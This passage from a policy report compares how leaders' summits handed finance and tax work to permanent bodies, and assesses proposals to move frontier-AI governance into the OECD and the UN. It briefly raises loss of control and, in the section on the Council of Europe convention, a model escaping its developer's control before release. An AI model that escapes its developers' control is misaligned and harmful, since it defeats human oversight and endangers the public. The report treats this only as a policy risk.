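2. Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. Closing them requires sustained investment and cooperation.
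3. Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN's universal membership makes it a distinctive place to bring them together.

The summary commits no one to anything. It describes what the co-chairs heard, and no government signed it. Even the New Delhi summit's declaration, whose projects were voluntary, was endorsed by 87 countries. The summary doesn't mention dangerous capabilities or loss of control under any of the four areas, although the panel had just warned the delegates about both.

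In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions of campaigners ask for much more. They call for binding accountability standards and for bans or moratoriums on the most dangerous uses, including systems that meaningfully increase the threat from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They also complain that participants from outside government had few chances to talk directly with governments, and that women and Indigenous peoples had too little voice.

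The next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, should produce something closer to an agreement. Its co-chairs must hold talks among governments to reach "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance. These understandings will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact. They will have no legal force, but because governments will have to negotiate them, they will be better evidence of what states accept than the Geneva summary is.

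### The Assembly, the Security Council and the ITU

The UN is several organisations with different powers. The table shows which of the five jobs of an international system the General Assembly, the Security Council and the ITU could each do. The ITU is one of the UN's specialised agencies, which are separate organisations, each set up by treaty to deal with a particular subject.

| Part of the UN | Who decides | Force of its decisions | Jobs it could do | Where it falls short |
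|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, with the panel and the Dialogue | 193 states with one vote each | Recommendations | Assess the science, agree broad norms and ask states for reports | It can't inspect developers or act within hours, and has little money for access |
| Security Council | 15 states, five of them with a veto | Can bind all members | Order a response to an emergency, or authorise inspections and sanctions | One veto stops it, and it has no AI experts of its own |
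| ITU | Its member states, with companies involved in technical work | Mostly voluntary standards | Write standards for testing, and widen access through connections and training | It has no authority over frontier developers |

The General Assembly suits the early stages of governance, when states are still deciding what the problem is. A resolution with broad support can give national governments common language for their laws. But the Assembly has no way to verify what a company in California or Hangzhou says about its AI.

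The Security Council can bind states, which the Assembly cannot, and it is not restricted to civilian AI. In 2004 it required every state to adopt laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. It could require similar laws against criminals who use AI to attack hospitals, because none of the five permanent members has an obvious interest in protecting such criminals. But the United States or China could veto any order to restrain its own frontier developers, and Britain, France and Russia have vetoes too.

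Changing the Council would be slower still. The Assembly ended another year of debate about the Council's membership at the same meeting where it created the AI panel. Japan, speaking also for Brazil, Germany and India, complained that the session had produced no substantial outcomes.

The ITU coordinates radio frequencies and sets technical standards for telecommunications. It held meetings on AI before the Assembly created its own. In July 2025, ministers and others from around 170 countries attended the AI Governance Dialogue at the ITU's AI for Good summit, according to the *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025). The ITU also helps to run the secretariat of the Assembly's Global Dialogue, which should reduce duplication between the two dialogues.

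At the 2026 summit, the ITU held a workshop on testing and benchmarking AI, and a Chinese research academy launched an initiative to pool the tools and skills needed to evaluate models. Such technical work could make results from different countries comparable, but how much risk to accept would remain a political decision.

The ITU is also good at attracting companies. Its new AI for Good Global Commission has about 44 members, including heads of state and senior figures from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. The commission's priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline. That focus makes the ITU well suited to work on access, but it gives the executives no reason to discuss the dangers of their own models.

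### Is universal membership worth the delay?

In the 33 months between Guterres setting up the advisory body and the first Global Dialogue, the UN produced a panel, a meeting and a summary. If the length of software tasks AI could complete had doubled every seven months over that period, the slower of the panel's two figures, it would have grown to about 26 times its starting value. At the faster figure, a doubling every four months, it would have grown to about 300 times.

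Budget cuts and a change of leadership could slow the UN further. It has been cutting staff and spending since 2025, partly because the United States, its largest contributor, has withheld money. Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026. He promoted the AI panel from the start and told governments "do not wait" when its report came out. His successor will have about four months to prepare for the New York meeting and may care less about AI, though the panel should survive the change because its members' terms don't depend on the Secretary-General.

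One argument for accepting the delay is that a released model can be misused in any country. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, and anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards. A criminal can then run the model in a country outside any group of advanced democracies, where only the local authorities can make an arrest. A smaller group could write better rules and still have no way to act there. The local authorities are more likely to help if their government had a say in the rules and received some of the benefits. They may also be the first to see a new kind of misuse, or a failure in a language that no frontier laboratory tests.

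The opposing argument is that two governments and the handful of firms that build the models could reduce the danger from new frontier systems without waiting for the other 191 states. A universal meeting gives those states equal time to raise other needs, and the consultation showed that governments would put capacity-building first. This is a fair priority for a country with few computers, but it does nothing to stop a laboratory from losing control of a model next year. The need for consensus also encourages vague wording, and the areas of convergence in the Geneva summary left out the panel's most serious warnings. The United States, whose consent matters most, has little interest in the forum.

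Each argument holds for some tasks. Including every country has not slowed scientific assessment much, since the panel produced its report in about three months and found weaknesses that a narrower group might have missed. Efforts to widen access clearly need the countries that lack it. Emergency response and checks on frontier developers can't wait for 193 governments to agree, but a smaller group could start them and let others join. UN members would then have reason to want the UN panel to examine the results, because most of them have no other way to tell whether the frontier powers are keeping their commitments.

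According to Tanner and colleagues, specialists who met in July 2026 doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much of substance unless the United States and China first cooperated on a specific issue, such as how to respond to an incident involving a model with public weights. One of them thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions.

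## How have other issues moved from leaders' meetings to permanent bodies?

Leaders' meetings have passed work on finance and tax to permanent bodies before. The G7 set up a task force against money laundering in 1989. The G20 created a board to monitor financial stability in 2009, and in 2013 it backed an OECD plan to rewrite corporate tax rules. All three efforts continued after the summits that started them, although the tax agreement survived only because other governments exempted American companies from much of it.

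### Money laundering: the Financial Action Task Force

Money laundering means disguising the proceeds of crime as legitimate income. In 1987 the UN estimated the worldwide proceeds of drug trafficking at $300 billion, and many countries had no law against laundering them. Traffickers could usually put money out of reach of the police by moving it across a border. G7 leaders responded at their Paris summit in July 1989 by creating the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). FATF's official history, *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), lists its original tasks: to study how criminals laundered money, review what governments were doing about it, and set out what more they should do. The 16 founding members were the G7 states, the European Commission and eight other countries with relevant experience, including Switzerland and Luxembourg.

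Within a year, FATF's members had agreed on 40 Recommendations, a form of soft law. These set out what laws governments should pass and what they should require of their banks, such as identifying the people behind an account and reporting suspicious payments. FATF set up a secretariat at the OECD in Paris in 1991–92 with three full-time staff, and by 2019 the secretariat had about 50. FATF has never been part of the OECD, however, and takes its own decisions. It has no founding treaty, and governments kept renewing its temporary mandate for 30 years before making it open-ended in April 2019.

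FATF checks compliance through mutual evaluations, in which officials from some countries examine another:

1. A team of experts compares the country's laws with the 40 Recommendations.
2. The team visits the country and rates it on 11 practical goals, such as whether investigators make good use of reports from banks.
3. Other governments comment on the draft, and the members discuss it before publication.
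4. Bad results lead to closer review. A country qualifies, for instance, if it falls well short on 20 of the 40 Recommendations or gets the lowest rating on six of the 11 goals.
5. The country agrees an action plan with deadlines, and FATF can name it publicly while it carries out the plan.

France, Sweden and Britain volunteered for the first evaluations in 1991. FATF did not start naming countries until 2000, when its first list included Israel and Russia. Both reformed their laws and later became members.

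FATF now keeps two lists. Countries on the "grey list" have promised to correct their weaknesses under FATF's supervision. This list had 22 names in June 2026, according to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), and FATF removed four of them in October. The "black list", for the most serious cases, still consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

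### How a list can hurt a country that never joined

The pressure on a grey-listed country comes from banks. FATF can't fine a government, and a grey listing doesn't forbid any payment. But a small bank in a listed country usually needs an account with a large foreign bank to send and receive dollars. The large bank's regulators expect it to consider FATF's lists, and the US Treasury reminds American banks of this whenever the lists change. The large bank may therefore ask for more documents, delay payments or close the account. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) argues that banks and investors can enforce standards that are not legally binding in this way.

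That threat helps to explain how a body that began with 16 members came to set rules for almost everyone. FATF now has 40 members, according to the Austrian Finance Ministry's *Financial Action Task Force*, and nine regional bodies apply its standards to other countries. By 2019, 205 countries and territories had committed to the Recommendations. China joined in 2007 and held the presidency in 2019–20. Members can be suspended, however, and FATF (2026) confirmed in June that Russia's suspension still stood.

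In March 2019 the UN Security Council made a FATF standard, which began in a small group, binding on all UN members. It required every state to make the financing of terrorism a crime, even where the money has no link to a particular attack.

### Evidence on whether the lists work

Researchers disagree about how much a listing costs. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, compared countries' banking and capital inflows before and after FATF published its grey lists, and found that they fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. For a country with a quarterly GDP of $20 billion, the loss would be $260 million to $520 million. The losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies, and only 40% to 70% of the lost flows returned once a country left the list.

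Earlier results were less clear. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, questioned whether markets punish listed countries at all. Banks already consult many competing lists and can buy detailed information about individual customers, so a warning about a whole country may add little to what they know. The newer study is better at detecting a sudden change because it uses more frequent data and the exact dates of publication. The lists could also work without doing much damage, if finance ministers believe a listing will be expensive and pass laws to avoid one.

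There is good evidence that governments pass the laws. By February 2019 FATF had publicly named 69 countries, and 44 had made the required reforms and left the process. FATF (2022) found that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012.

It is much less clear that the laws stop criminals. The same stocktake rated 97% of 120 countries low or moderate at preventing laundering and terrorist financing in the private sector. Only 9% were substantially effective at showing who really owns a company. FATF complained that many governments took a "tick box" approach and paid little attention to results. Lagarda and Verastegui measured the effect on finance, not on laundering. A similar AI body might persuade a hundred governments to adopt a law on frontier models without making any model safer.

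### Corporate tax: from the G20 to the OECD

A multinational company can reduce its tax bill by reporting profits in a country with low taxes, even if it has few staff or customers there. A government acting alone has trouble preventing this, because the company can move the profits again. In 2013 the G20 endorsed a 15-action OECD plan to address the problem. The OECD's tax staff and national officials drafted the detailed rules, and in 2016 the OECD opened the work to any country willing to apply them. The resulting group, the Inclusive Framework, now has 147 members.

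In October 2021 most of its members agreed on a package with two parts, or "pillars". The first, which has never taken effect, would let countries tax some of the profits of the largest multinationals according to where their customers are. The second is a minimum tax of 15% for groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million.

If a country stays outside the minimum tax, other countries can collect it instead. Suppose a French group has a subsidiary that earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. Leaving aside the allowances for staff and buildings, the tax falls €10 million short of the 15% minimum. The country where the subsidiary earned the money can collect that sum itself. If it doesn't, France can collect it from the parent company, and if France doesn't, other countries where the group operates can. A government that refuses to take part therefore gives up revenue to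 other governments without saving its companies any tax.

This threat worked against small tax havens, but the United States was strong enough to resist it. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States unless Congress adopted it. Congress then considered extra taxes on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies. It dropped the idea in June 2025, when the G7 agreed to exempt corporate groups with American parent companies.

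The other countries accepted the exemption six months later. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the Inclusive Framework excluded American groups from the rules that let a parent's country or third countries collect the missing tax, on the grounds that American law already taxes their profits adequately. Other countries can apply for the same treatment, but the accountancy network RSM notes that only the United States qualified when the OECD announced the deal on 5 January 2026. The accountancy firm Grant Thornton explains that the country where an American group's subsidiary earns its profit can still charge the top-up, and that the group must still file information returns.

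Tax campaigners Milin and Georges, in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, call the settlement fragmented and flawed but prefer it to abandoning the minimum tax. That seems fair, since the tax still applies to large corporate groups based elsewhere. But the way governments reached the settlement matters for AI, because seven of them settled the main point before a group of 147 wrote it into the rules.

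### Corporate tax: from the OECD to the UN

Developing countries had already begun looking for another place to negotiate. They could join the Inclusive Framework, but the G20 and the OECD had set its agenda before most of them joined. In December 2022 Nigeria, acting for the African states, proposed a resolution in the UN General Assembly that started talks on tax cooperation, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–19 November 2025* (2025) recounts. Two years later, the Assembly approved terms of reference for a tax convention.

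Formal negotiations on a UN tax treaty began in February 2025, and the United States walked out of the opening session. The remaining governments are drafting a framework convention and two protocols, one on taxing cross-border services, including digital ones, and the other on preventing and resolving disputes. Bajpai (2026), in *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*, says the negotiators have three years and nine sessions to finish. The final text is due in 2027.

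Progress so far is mostly procedural. At the fifth session, in New York in August 2026, governments began drafting the text line by line. Tax Justice Network Africa's *Updates from the Fifth Session of the historic Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee* (2026) reports that the African states wanted to keep the articles on objectives and principles unchanged. The session did not settle which countries may tax what, or how much authority the OECD should keep, according to Africa Confidential's *African negotiators claim ground in global tax battle* (2026). The sixth session was due to open in Nairobi at the end of November.

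Tax has therefore only partly moved from the OECD to the UN. The OECD still runs the minimum tax, while the UN is writing a treaty that may overlap with it. If the treaty succeeds, governments could have two sets of rules, with the United States outside the treaty and largely exempt from the minimum tax. The OECD risks a similar reaction with the G7's Hiroshima code for AI developers, because most of the countries that support the code had no part in writing it.

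### The Financial Stability Board

The G20 moved much faster after the financial crisis of 2007–08. Regulators from about a dozen mostly rich countries had been meeting in a Financial Stability Forum, which had a small secretariat at the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation in Basel that serves central banks. The crisis spread to emerging economies that had no seat on the Forum. The Banque de France, the French central bank, says this narrow membership was the main reason the Forum was no longer suitable.

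In November 2008 the G20 decided to admit emerging economies to the Financial Stability Forum, and by 2 April 2009 its leaders had agreed to replace the Forum with the Financial Stability Board. BIS's *Financial Stability Forum re-established as the Financial Stability Board* (2009) announced a broader mandate and a larger membership. The Korea Times' *What is FSB?* (2010) reported that the new members included China, India, Brazil, Russia and South Korea. The Board took over the Forum's secretariat in Basel, so the leaders didn't have to find a building or recruit new staff.

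The Board's job is to coordinate the work of national financial authorities and international standard-setters, under the charter of the Financial Stability Board (2009). It can't give orders to a bank or a government, but its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators, so many of the people who agree a standard in Basel can apply it at home. In 2011 the G20 called for the Board to have a lasting organisational basis and more resources, according to the Board's *History of the FSB*.

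The Board publishes an annual list of banks whose failure could endanger the world economy, which is one of its best-known products. National regulators make these banks hold extra capital to absorb losses in a crisis. The Board has also tracked the decline since 2015 in the accounts that banks hold for one another across borders, which a FATF listing can also damage. It's difficult to say how much safer this work has made finance, because national regulators and other standard-setters also contributed.

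### Four conditions for a lasting transfer

The three cases suggest four conditions for a successful transfer. The table shows how far each case met them.

| Condition | Money laundering | Corporate tax | Financial stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A precise mandate | Study the laundering of drug money and propose remedies | Carry out 15 actions against profit-shifting | Coordinate regulators and look for dangers to the system, a broader task |
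| A technical secretariat | Three staff at first, about 50 by 2019 | The OECD's existing tax staff | A small team in Basel, inherited from the Forum |
| A cost for staying outside | Banks may treat a listed country as risky | Other governments can collect the missing tax | Mainly the loss of a say in the standards |
| The consent of the largest power | The United States was a founder | Given in 2021, withdrawn in 2025 and regained through an exemption | The United States joined, and so did China |

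The Financial Stability Board lasted even though it did little to penalize outsiders, probably because the largest financial powers were already members. The tax agreement met the first three conditions and still nearly collapsed when the United States withdrew, so American consent looks more important than the other conditions. But all three bodies deal with money and all three survived, so we can't tell from them how often such transfers fail or whether the same conditions would be enough for other subjects.

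### Would frontier AI meet the conditions?

Governments could give a body a precise mandate for frontier AI, but they would have to choose a much smaller task than "AI governance". A common form and deadline for reporting serious incidents would be about as specific as FATF's first assignment. The mandate could grow later, as FATF's did when it took on terrorist financing after the attacks of September 2001 and the financing of weapons of mass destruction in 2012. The comparison is weaker on motive, because no government at the Paris summit wanted more drug money in its banks, whereas most governments want more AI and disagree about which of its dangers are serious.

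An AI body with three staff in a borrowed office would be easy to set up, and the OECD already has more people than that working on AI. Expert evaluators would be harder to find. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) borrows its evaluators from governments whose regulators can demand a bank's records and withdraw its licence. Banks know more about their own business than regulators do, but there are thousands of banks, and they must keep records for inspection.

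A few companies hold most of the relevant knowledge about frontier AI, and government testers often depend on voluntary access. In a mutual evaluation, evaluators could compare two countries' AI laws, but they could not establish whether a developer's safeguards worked unless they could test the model. Several AI security institutes have staff who could run such tests, so a new body might borrow them, as FATF borrows financial experts, if developers gave them access.

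Mutual evaluation is also slow. FATF's current round began in late 2025 and will take nearly six years. Each country gets up to three years to make the most important improvements. At the rate METR measured in November 2026, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would double ten times in three years. Reviews of national laws could still be useful after that delay, but any findings about a particular model would be obsolete. An AI body would need to check developers continuously, or at least before each major release.

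Penalising countries that stay outside would be harder still. The nearest equivalents to banks are the companies that sell chips and rent out computing power, which could refuse customers from a country that ignored the rules. This could stop a developer from escaping regulation by moving to a small state with no rules, much as FATF's lists put pressure on financial havens to reform. But Google and several other owners of large data centres also develop frontier models or invest in companies that do, so they would be enforcing rules against themselves and their business partners.

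The burden would also fall on the wrong countries. Grey listing does most harm to countries whose banks depend on foreign finance, and a ban on chips or computing power would do most harm to countries with little of their own. It would put no pressure on the United States and only some on China, which makes some of its own chips. A poor country could lose the AI tools its hospitals use because its parliament was slow to pass a law, and FATF's experience suggests that some suppliers might not return afterwards.

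Governments could avoid some of this by listing companies, as the Financial Stability Board does with banks. So few companies develop frontier models that a body could examine each of them. But the list of banks has consequences because national regulators set their capital requirements, and a list of AI developers would need similar support from the US and Chinese governments.

The precedents are least encouraging about getting consent from both the United States and China. In 1989 China mattered little to international banking, so FATF could start without it and admit it 18 years later. An AI body that started without China would leave out the developers of about a third of the notable models in 2025. The Financial Stability Board included both countries from the beginning, but it was created only after a financial crisis had damaged economies around the world.

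The tax settlement offers a way to bring back a reluctant United States, but it would be hard to use for frontier AI. Governments exempted American multinationals from parts of the minimum tax and could still apply it in full to large groups from Europe, Japan and elsewhere. If they exempted American developers from a rule on frontier models, most of the companies still covered would be Chinese, and Beijing would have little reason to accept the rule.

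## What are the proposals for moving summit results into the OECD and the UN?

Leaders created the Financial Action Task Force and the Financial Stability Board by giving a defined task to a small permanent staff. They have not done the same for frontier AI, but researchers and politicians have proposed several ways they could. The most cautious plan would keep the AI summits independent and connect them to the UN, while the most ambitious would send international inspectors into data centres. None of the plans would make the OECD responsible for the whole task, partly because China is not a member.

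### Keeping the summits separate

Velasco and colleagues wrote their memo at Oxford in January 2025, just before the Paris summit. The group included Chinese scholars, two Google DeepMind employees and Henry de Zoete, who had led Britain's preparations for the Bletchley summit. They wanted to keep the summits and give them more structure because they thought no other forum dealt specifically with the most capable systems.

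Each annual summit would have two tracks. In Track 1, a core group of governments would negotiate on frontier AI, with the leading companies as observers. The suggested core group is the European Union and 15 countries, including the United States, China and India. Track 2 would bring in many more countries to discuss how AI could serve the public.

The early summits also had a larger and a smaller meeting. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes the smaller one as focused on American allies, while China took part in the larger one. The Oxford plan would bring China into the smaller group, where governments would do the hard bargaining.

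For continuity, the past, present and next hosts would form a troika and plan the agenda over several years. A committee of Track 1 members would decide what that track discussed. A small permanent unit would work alongside each host's own team and monitor earlier promises. Ministers and technical experts would also meet between summits. Velasco and colleagues considered a full secretariat inside an existing organisation, but warned that countries outside that organisation, such as China in the case of the OECD, might not trust it.

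Very little would move to the UN under this plan. The summits and the UN would coordinate their calendars and exchange information, but the core group would continue to negotiate on frontier AI. The plan could start by political agreement, without a treaty. The United States or China could weaken it by staying away, and a host could ignore much of the shared agenda because hosts would keep the final say over what their summits produced.

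Countries outside the core group would also have reason to object. The suggested list has no African or Latin American member, although Kenya already belonged to the network of government testing institutes.

Parts of the plan have since come about, though governments may have arrived at them independently. The summits are now roughly annual, and governments know the next two hosts. Switzerland is coordinating with the hosts before and after it, which is close to the proposed troika. But the summits still have no permanent staff, and the New Delhi declaration left out frontier AI. Under the Oxford rules, only Track 1 members could bid to host. Switzerland was not on the suggested list of members, so it might not have qualified to host the 2027 summit.

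### New York University's roadmap for the UN

Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, would give the UN much more to do. Writing for New York University's Center on International Cooperation six months before the first UN Global Dialogue, they proposed that governments use the Dialogue to prepare a "Global AI Governance Roadmap". It would bring existing efforts together in one text with six annexes:

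1. A framework for evaluating frontier models, with common tests, shared categories of risk and thresholds for what developers must disclose.
2. A declaration on information integrity, covering the labelling of AI-generated content and the protection of elections.
3. A framework for access to computing power, data and skills, with regional centres and a voluntary fund.
4. Guidelines for governments' own use of AI, which would also apply to their private contractors.
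5. A mechanism to help different national rules work together, with minimum standards for documentation and templates for countries that want to recognise one another's procedures.
6. A paper on which international bodies should do what.

The frontier evaluation framework would continue the summits' unfinished work. Governments agreed at Bletchley on the need for shared testing, and at Seoul they promised common risk thresholds. Under the roadmap, the UN Scientific Panel and national regulators would develop the framework together, drawing on the G7's Hiroshima process.

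Camelli and de Mooij allow 24 months for preparing the text. Governments would spend the first six months consulting and agreeing on the six subjects. Over the next year, experts and officials would hold discussions and prepare material for each annex. In the last six months, governments would negotiate a draft and send it to the General Assembly. If the process began in January 2026, the text would arrive around the beginning of 2028, during the session in which the Assembly is due to review the Global Digital Compact.

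The plan requires more of the panel than its mandate allows. Camelli and de Mooij describe a body that collects and validates safety data, defines test procedures and recommends benchmarks. The Assembly limited the panel to existing research and gave it no such powers. Governments would have to either widen that mandate or have the AI security institutes, which already test models, write most of the framework.

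The first Dialogue, in July 2026, also fell short of the plan. Camelli and de Mooij wanted it to settle the roadmap's structure, but the co-chairs' summary did not mention dangerous capabilities, the subject of the most important annex for frontier AI. The "common understandings" due from the New York meeting in May 2027 could include an outline of a testing framework, but that would be far less than six finished annexes.

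No country has a veto in the General Assembly, so a majority could adopt the roadmap over American objections. The United States could then ignore it, and developers could refuse access to their models. Camelli and de Mooij also expect resistance from governments that have invested in the Hiroshima process and the summits. Camelli and de Mooij would present the roadmap as a complement to those efforts, but governments that built the Hiroshima code might not believe that it is one.

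### Dividing the work among existing bodies

The sixth annex could also serve by itself as a more modest plan. The UN would map what existing organisations do, find the gaps and help governments decide which body should lead on each task. For instance, the OECD could keep collecting company reports while the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) worked on technical standards. Each organisation would keep its own members, staff and rules.

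Camelli and de Mooij mention three possible coordinators: an AI governance council, a committee of UN agencies, and a global observatory. *International AI Institutions* describes an earlier proposal for such an observatory, which would keep a standard database of incidents and a register of the most important AI systems, and publish an annual report on the state of AI. These tasks would fill a gap, because the OECD's public monitor finds incidents mainly through the news.

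The Assembly could start by asking the Secretary-General for the options paper. It could not direct the OECD, whose members would have to accept any new role. The United States belongs to both the UN and the OECD and could object in either. But it has said that it objects to new oversight bodies, and it might find it harder to object to a list of what existing bodies already do.

According to *International AI Institutions*, by Maas and Villalobos, states have increasingly extended existing institutions instead of creating new ones, and the United States has moved from treaties towards non-binding agreements. A division of labour would suit both trends. It has already begun without a coordinator, since the OECD is using its new questionnaire to ask companies about commitments they made at Seoul and New Delhi.

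The OECD and the UN are now working on overlapping corporate tax rules, and Camelli and de Mooij cite the tension between them as an example of what parallel processes can cause. Governments would do better to divide the work on AI before two groups of officials have each spent years on a text.

A more serious limit of coordination is that no existing international body has the right to inspect a frontier developer, so a coordinator would have no body to call on for an inspection. The coordinator could reduce duplication and help a small country find the right office, but the power to inspect would have to come from national laws or a treaty.

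### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe (2024) already has a treaty on AI, the convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its members negotiated the treaty with several other countries, separately from the AI summits. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Other signatories include the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan.

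The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. The European Union, which is not a member state, ratified in May 2026, and in late October the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed no other ratification. Even if four more signatories ratified in December 2026, the convention could not take effect before April 2027.

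The convention in its present form would do little about frontier AI. It applies fully to public authorities and companies acting for them, but each government can choose how to deal with other private companies. The EU has declared it will rely on its AI Act, and Norway will apply the convention's principles to private companies directly. Ukraine has chosen unspecified "other appropriate measures".

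Several exclusions matter more for frontier developers. Governments need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover defence at all. It also generally excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A model that escaped its developer's control before release might therefore fall outside the treaty until it had harmed someone. SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who called the principles and obligations "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that she seriously questioned whether they could be enforced.

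Governments could build on the convention, because its preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues. A protocol could, for example, require developers to report serious incidents. Participating governments must already submit a report within two years of joining on what they have done, so part of the reporting process would already exist. But China did not help to draft the convention. It could join only by invitation after the convention took effect, and any existing party could block that invitation.

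### A framework convention, and Darren Jones's call for a treaty

A UN framework convention would let China take part from the beginning. Governments first agree on a treaty with general aims, regular meetings and a secretariat. They then add protocols with specific duties, and each protocol binds only the states that ratify it. The UN's tax negotiators are using this design. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, cites work by Maas on a framework convention for AI.

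The ozone treaties are an encouraging precedent. Governments adopted a general convention in 1985 and, two years later, the Montreal Protocol, which restricts the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Velasco and colleagues attribute the protocol's success partly to its clearly defined scope. An AI protocol on incident reports could be similarly narrow. If it covered all "unsafe AI" instead, negotiators could spend years trying to agree on a definition.

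The General Assembly could open negotiations by majority vote, as it did for tax. No state could veto the convention there, but the United States or China could refuse to ratify it or any protocol that affected its developers. A framework convention would let both countries accept general duties and regular meetings while they argued about inspections. The risk is that no protocols follow and the treaty requires governments to do little more than attend meetings.

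In September 2026 Darren Jones, a former British Cabinet Office minister, asked for a "new multi-national treaty" on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. He made the request in a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann, after two Anthropic researchers warned publicly that AI might kill everyone. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance at more than 10% within a decade.

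Jones said he wanted a "safety first approach" and not a ban on innovation. The published extracts do not explain what developers would have to do or who would check them. He wrote to both the OECD and the UN, which have very different memberships. If the OECD's members negotiated the treaty, they might finish the text sooner, but China would have no part in writing it. Negotiations at the UN would include China, but they might take longer because almost every other country would also have a seat.

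Neither Guterres nor Cormann can conclude a treaty on behalf of governments. The Cabinet Office replied that no country could tackle the risks alone and that Britain would continue to test models, but it did not address the treaty in its published comments. In November Burnham announced the Manchester Compact, which he hopes to negotiate through the G20.

### Inspecting developers or certifying countries

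Belfield proposes that an International AI Agency eventually take charge of inspections. He bases it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets standards for nuclear safeguards, inspects facilities and helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully. The AI agency would likewise set rules, carry out inspections and widen access to AI. It would focus on the largest training runs, which use huge numbers of chips to create a model.

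He proposes to build up to the agency in five phases:

1. AI security institutes test new frontier models.
2. The institutes share information and methods through their international network.
3. Governments use the AI summits to agree on safeguards, including thresholds for severe risks.
4. Officials begin checking companies against the safeguards, first through published documents and later with remote monitoring.
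5. Auditors inspect the largest data centres.

So the summits' results would become the agency's rules. Governments have made progress on the first two phases, although testing still depends on developers' cooperation. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from Britain's institute, according to AJ Bell. Governments are stuck on the third phase because they have not produced the shared thresholds they promised at Seoul.

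Critics of the nuclear comparison argue that governments do not agree on the dangers of AI as they did on those of nuclear weapons in 1957, when the IAEA began. They also argue that software is much harder to track than uranium. Some add that the IAEA itself has failed.

Belfield replies that tests of new models will produce the missing evidence about danger. He accepts that a finished model is intangible, but points out that training one requires enormous data centres and specialised chips, which inspectors can find. He also considers the IAEA a success. It began in the 1950s with limited safeguards for research reactors and small power reactors, and 178 of the UN's 193 members had joined by the time he wrote.

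Belfield's reply about the chips is his strongest, but it applies only to training. Someone who steals a finished model can run it on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it. Belfield also concedes that his plan would be less attractive if developers found much more efficient methods or could spread training across many sites.

Governments would have to create the agency by agreement, and either the United States or China could keep inspectors out of its own data centres. The main incentive Belfield proposes is a separate agreement that would bar countries without approved regulation from importing advanced chips. That would put little pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of those chips.

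Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a less intrusive system. Their proposed International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies or individual projects, by checking whether each country's regulation of civilian AI met international standards. National authorities would supervise developers. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* compares this approach to that of the international bodies for aviation and shipping.

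Countries would enforce the standards through trade. A government could ban imports of goods if AI from an uncertified country was used anywhere in their supply chain. For example, France could refuse a scanner that a French hospital had ordered from Japan if the Japanese manufacturer had used an AI model from an uncertified country to write the software. This would give the manufacturer a reason to choose another model. The original model's developer would lose business and might press its government to seek certification.

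Governments would find a certificate easier to accept than a foreign inspector, because they would keep control of sensitive information about their companies. But a country could have excellent laws and a regulator too weak to apply them. The import ban would also be hard to administer, since a customs officer cannot tell which AI model helped to write a scanner's software. And few governments would be able to refuse goods from the United States or China, so either country could in practice block the system by declining to take part.

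### Should the summits' safety report and the UN panel's report merge?

Governments have two international assessments of AI, the summits' International AI Safety Report and the UN Scientific Panel's report. Yoshua Bengio helps lead both. Belfield expected part of the summits' scientific work to move to the UN, but the safety report has continued alongside the panel.

The UN panel's work and the safety report overlap most on the gravest dangers. UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* reports the panel's warning of catastrophe, whether AI acts alone or people misuse it. Loss of control and misuse are also central subjects of the safety report. A merger would save scarce experts from reviewing the same studies twice, and a government with only two AI specialists would have one document to read instead of two. Merging would also give every UN member a connection to the work, whereas only 29 countries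 nominated advisers for the 2026 safety report.

The main argument against a merger is that frontier AI could get too little attention in a much broader report. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026) has findings in seven areas, including agriculture, culture, child safety and security. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget and Dennis (2024) recommended keeping two coordinated reports. The UN would lead a broad assessment that engaged its member states, and independent experts would write an annual report on the risks of advanced AI.

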